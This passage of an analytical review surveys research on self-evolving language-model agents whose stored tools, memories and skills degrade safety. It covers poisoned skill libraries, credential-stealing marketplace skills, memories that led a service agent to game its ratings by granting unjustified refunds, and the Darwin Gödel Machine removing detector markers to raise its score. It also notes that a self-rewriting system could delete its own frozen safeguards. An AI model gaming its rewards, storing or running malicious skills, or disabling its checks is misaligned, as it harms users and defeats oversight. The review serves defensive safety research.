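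The record is also incomplete, because OOPS programs can run edited copies of frozen code, and the edits can depend on the input. A reviewer who reads the store will find the original and the program that edits it, but not every version that may run. New programs can also combine old parts in ways that nobody considered when reviewing those parts, as with the skills for reading records and sending emails. Each new program therefore needs its own review, even if it consists almost entirely of calls to approved code.

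Large libraries make thorough review impractical. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of LEGO-Prover's roughly 20,000 lemmas would need about ten months of full-time work, without checking any combinations. A proof checker can do most of this work for lemmas, but no comparable tool can decide whether the skills an agent writes are acceptable. Harmful code, like useful code, probably becomes harder to find as the library grows. If newer programs mostly manage older ones, as Schmidhuber expected, reviewers will also have to trace longer chains of calls to understand each new item.

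Freezing helps reviewers because it keeps the evidence intact and makes some mistakes reversible, but it does not affect whether the system accepts a faulty program. Experience-based AI is a reasonable compromise because it never edits a granule but can delete one and add another. If it also archived deleted granules, reviewers would have a fixed record and the system could still remove its mistakes.

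Freezing protects a program only if the system cannot turn off the protection. Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine could use OOPS to search for proofs, and freeze each successful proof-writing program for later use. But the machine can rewrite all its software, including the code that freezes programs. If it proves that deleting the frozen programs is worthwhile, it will delete them. Anyone who relies on frozen programs for safety therefore has to enforce the freeze from outside the system, for example with storage that the system cannot overwrite.

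## Failures in systems that accumulate their own code and skills

The faulty sorting routine and the skills that leak customer records were invented examples, but since 2025 researchers have tested how readily language-model agents store harmful material and have searched published skills for security flaws. The failures they report have three main causes: an agent stores something faulty, it stores something that makes its later behavior worse, or an outsider supplies harmful content. The store caused a failure only if the same agent would have done better without it, and several of the studies don't make that comparison.

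In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for an agent's changes to itself that have unintended and harmful results. They tested four kinds of change: training the underlying model, accumulating memories, creating or adopting tools, and reorganizing the workflow (the sequence of steps that produces an answer). They used only safety benchmarks and constructed tasks, so their figures show what can go wrong but not how often it does in ordinary use.

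### Self-training and workflow changes

Two of the four tests involve no library, so they show how much can go wrong without one. In Absolute Zero, a language model invents programming tasks and trains itself by solving them. Every version that Shao and colleagues tested gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after this training, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training and measured safety every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

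The workflow test used AFlow, a system that searches for workflows that score well on programming problems. AFlow started with a single step that writes an answer. After 20 rounds, its best workflow wrote three answers independently and then selected one. With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%, and carried out 83.1% of them, up from 54.4%.

The number of attempts may explain most of this change. If each attempt has an independent 36.3% chance of ending in a refusal, all three will end in refusal only 4.8% of the time. Shao and colleagues also found that the selection step could pick a more detailed but more harmful answer. An agent designed from the start to make three attempts would probably have behaved the same way. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step lowered the share of malicious requests the agent carried out to 77.5%.

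### Faulty tools that agents keep

The test closest to library learning had 25 cases, each based on a different type of security flaw. An agent first received a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and could save the code it wrote as a tool. It then received a similar task in which a flaw could do damage, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite files outside the folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely and, if not, whether the stored tool was faulty or the agent had used a sound tool carelessly.

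| Model | Faulty stored tool | Sound tool, unsafe use | All unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 28% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 34.5% | 31.0% | 65.5% |

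Shao and colleagues give a figure of over 76% in their introduction, but only GPT-4o reached 76%, and the average is 65.5%. Each of the 25 cases counts for four percentage points, so most of the differences between models are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, but it was also the judge. The agents' instructions encouraged them to create reusable tools and gave no specific advice about security.

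In the main results, no agent did the second task without a stored tool. A model that wrote a faulty unpacking tool for the first task might well have written the same faulty code for the second. Storing the tool would then have preserved the mistake without adding to the number of unsafe results. Giving the agents only the second task would show how much of the 65.5% comes from reuse. Storage could still cause more harm over time, because later programs inherit the fault.

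Careless use of sound tools is harder to prevent by testing the tools. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removes a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The tool worked as the agent had intended and would have passed any test based on the first task.

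Shao and colleagues therefore propose two checks, neither of which they tested: a scan for known flaws before a tool enters the store, and a review by a language model each time the agent wants to use it in a new setting. The evidence that checks and maintenance improve task performance is better. Li reports that verifier quality made a 30-point difference in one skill-learning system. In another, AutoRefine, switching off periodic pruning and merging lowered the success rate on travel-planning tasks from 35.6% to 31.1%. The library grew to 4.5 times the size, and the share of it in use fell from 71% to 8%. Neither result shows whether the remaining skills were safer.

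### Harmless memories and harmful conduct

A store can also change how an agent behaves even when nothing in it is faulty. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, then gave it requests for malicious code. With the stored strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

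This comparison uses the same model with and without memory, so the change must come from the added material, which could mean the strategies themselves, the longer prompt, or the accompanying instruction to learn from earlier successes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points to the strategies, based on a reading of cases in which a retrieved memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some of these memories, such as instructions for lighting something in a household task, were harmless in themselves but dangerous in a sensitive setting. Because the memories consist mainly of actions to take, they can lead an agent to act when it should stop.

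Memories can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. In 40 constructed cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, researchers gave seven models invented records in which a questionable action had usually earned a good rating. In one case, a model only reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the records against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. No model did so without the records, which is strong evidence that the records caused the behavior.

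In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memories over 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it went on to offer refunds whether or not they made sense. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine when it removed the markers for its hallucination detector, the agent improved its score in a way that defeated the score's purpose. Some of the simulated feedback encouraged this kind of behavior. For example, one prompt told the simulated customer to give a high score only if a salesperson lied about a drone. The experiment shows that an agent with stored memories can keep repeating behavior that bad feedback rewarded, but it doesn't show that ordinary feedback is this bad.

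Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and reduced the share of malicious requests it carried out from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with misleading records, the unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction adds almost no overhead, but agents with no memory were still much safer in both tests.

### Unsafe procedures saved as skills

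*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a skill library itself can carry harm. For example, a user might ask an agent to write a setup script that also sends confidential settings to an outside server, and to save the procedure as the team's standard. If another user asks for the standard setup much later, the agent follows the saved skill and sends the settings out again, although this user didn't ask it to.

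Mao and colleagues tested four agents with five methods of learning skills, plus one agent's built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. Each combination went through 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In the first 18 tasks of each sequence, groups of three malicious tasks alternated with groups of three related harmless ones. The last three tasks were also harmless and took place in a new session. They cleared everything except the skill library between tasks, so earlier tasks could affect later ones only through the library.

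All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there (14 according to a second judge model). With the learning method EvoSkill, 25% to 31% of the new-session tasks ended in harm on every agent. No tasks ended in harm with SkillOpt, because the agents either did not retrieve its unsafe skills or did not act on them harmfully.

Agents whose library never changed caused almost no harm in the new session. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones but let the agents keep learning, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Most of the harm therefore depended on both the malicious tasks and a library that preserved what the agents did in them.

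However, the researchers designed the experiment to produce this failure. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, and all the sequences were built around three patterns that had already led to unsafe skills or harmful reuse in preliminary tests. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which carried out 44% to 65% of the malicious tasks even without learning. An agent that refused more of these tasks would have fewer unsafe procedures to save.

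A few malicious tasks may be enough to raise the rate of harm. In two of the combinations, it rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates in the study's other comparisons, so the size of this increase is uncertain. Later harmless experience did not remove the problem. Learning from malicious and harmless tasks together, instead of in separate batches, changed the rate of harm by less than 2.5 points.

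### What it costs to keep unsafe skills out

Mao and colleagues also tested remedies. Their system, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent uses it. One model looks for unsafe steps in a new skill, and another can delete or narrow those steps but cannot add text. The system records each skill's origin, revisions and results. It ranks skills by usefulness and risk, counts harmful outcomes against the skills the agent retrieved, and retires a skill when the evidence against it is strong enough.

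The experiments compared SafeEvolve with two existing security tools, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper, and with a version that judged skills only by usefulness. Another version, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks. The table gives results for the new session, averaged over two learning methods on one agent.

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the harmless task |
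|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve was by far the best at keeping unsafe skills out of use, but it also removed steps that harmless tasks needed. Its advantage over SecureClaw in preventing harm, 4.0% against 4.7%, is a single task out of the 150 in each row, while SecureClaw's agents completed 29 more of the harmless tasks. On these figures SecureClaw looks like the better choice, although it leaves more unsafe skills in use, which could cause harm later.

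Dropping skills that didn't help also prevented more than half of the harm, without any safety check, and raised the completion rate. Ordinary maintenance may therefore be a good first safety measure. But none of the remedies did much to stop agents from carrying out malicious tasks during learning. Even with SafeEvolve, agents carried out 66% of these tasks, compared with 70% without protection.

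### Harmful content from outsiders

An agent can also take in harmful code written by others. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into copies of eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Of the six models tested, the best refused 7.3% of the samples, and two refused only one sample each. Explicitly telling models to assess safety before converting a project raised the refusal rate to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but almost a third of the samples still got through. Because every sample was malicious, the test did not measure how many safe projects the instruction would block.

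An agent that ran the code once and stored nothing would also risk this failure. With a library, the agent may run the code again on many later tasks without another check.

*EvoSkill Injection* (2026) tested this more directly by planting malicious skills in three agents that learn from experience, including Voyager. All three gave more harmful responses than they did with clean libraries, which suggests the planted skills were responsible. One agent also became less useful because it refused many more requests, including some it had previously answered.

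Attacks like these also occur outside experiments. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) cites reports of published skills that tried to steal private information from Mac computers or divert cryptocurrency. The harmful material came from other people, so these cases show the danger of installing shared skills, not of agents learning by themselves.

### How many shared skills have flaws

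In December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces for *Agent Skills in the Wild*. Removing duplicates, very short files and other unsuitable entries left 31,132. A scanner with fixed rules and a set of language-model filters selected 12,847 candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each one. The final list contained 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the 31,132.

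Many of these flaws are signs of carelessness. About half of the flagged skills, or 12.8% of all skills, had only low-severity problems, such as relying on outside software without specifying an exact version. Another 8.1% had medium-severity problems, which could be careless or deliberate. The remaining 5.2% had high-severity ones, such as disguised code or the collection of passwords. When Liu and colleagues examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. One skill in their case studies, which offered cloud backup and had 2,847 downloads, secretly sent users' credentials to an outside server.

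To check their method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The method had flagged 60 of these, eight of them wrongly, and had missed 11 of the 63 that the researchers considered flawed. If the same error rate applies to the whole list, about 1,100 of the 8,126 flagged skills are false positives. Liu and colleagues put the true share of flawed skills at 23–30%. But the researchers used the same list of suspicious patterns as the method, so a skill that both judged flawed wouldn't necessarily do harm. Security-testing tools were a particular problem because they have to look for passwords and sensitive files. In a sample of 60 that the method had flagged, 68% appeared legitimate.

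The study may also have missed some malicious skills. About 17% of the original collection disappeared before the researchers could analyze it, perhaps partly because a marketplace had removed harmful skills. In a small trial that ran 25 of the skills the method was most confident about, 72% proved exploitable.

A larger study suggests that scanners greatly overstate the number of malicious skills. Holzbauer and colleagues analyzed 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Of 27,111 skills examined by the same five scanners, 8,402 were flagged by at least one, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

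The researchers then took a sample of skills that both a scanner and a language model had rated as high-risk, and compared each skill with the software project it belonged to. A skill that reads passwords is less suspicious in a password manager than in a drawing program. Of the 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious after this comparison.

That figure could be too low. The check read only short extracts from each project, and a careful attacker could make a whole project look innocent. It also left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest flagging rates, because its skills had no GitHub project for comparison. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and found them all harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of the flagged projects could still be harmful.

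The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Liu and colleagues counted any pattern that could be dangerous, while Holzbauer and colleagues looked for signs of bad intent. An honest project can, for example, contain a skill that handles passwords carelessly. Together the studies indicate that careless skills are common and deliberately malicious ones much rarer. A further study, described in *SkillProbe* (2026), tested the behaviour of 98,380 skills and confirmed that some steal data and others take control of the agent.

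Security flaws in skills may be hard to fix. Huang and colleagues ran a scanner on skills before and after developers tried to make them more secure, and the reported risk fell in only a small fraction of cases. But scanners disagree so much that some of these repairs may have worked even when the reported risk didn't change.

### Origins, permissions and rollback

Recording where a skill came from helps protect against outsiders, but a link to the source is not enough. Some marketplaces only link to a skill on GitHub, so whoever controls that address controls the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned addresses that a stranger could have taken over. They reserved the account names to prevent this and recommended that marketplaces distribute their own copies of skills. Comparing a skill with its surrounding project cost them about one cent, or a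 fifth of a cent when they could reuse parts of the prompt, so a marketplace could afford to repeat the check regularly.

Limited permissions and isolation reduce the damage when a check fails. Liu and colleagues note that users tend to approve a whole skill without seeing everything it can do, and the skill may then be able to read files and open network connections without further approval. They recommend that each skill declare the access it needs and run in an environment that grants only that access. A drawing skill with no network access could not send passwords anywhere, even if scanners had missed its hidden code. Neither study measured how much harm such limits would prevent or how many useful skills they would break.

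Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, saved versions that have passed safety tests, and a tested way to restore them. Skill-V's version numbers would not be enough, because they serve only as a history. None of these studies measured the effect of rollback. In Mao and colleagues' tests, an unsafe procedure could enter the library early and survive later revisions, so returning to a version without it could remove most of the agent's later skills. Rollback also cannot recover data that an agent has already sent out.

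Human review is the most labour-intensive remedy. The researchers who labelled skills for Liu and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each, so reviewing the flagged skills alone would take one person one to two years. Shao and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and for any change to an agent's basic goals or safety rules.
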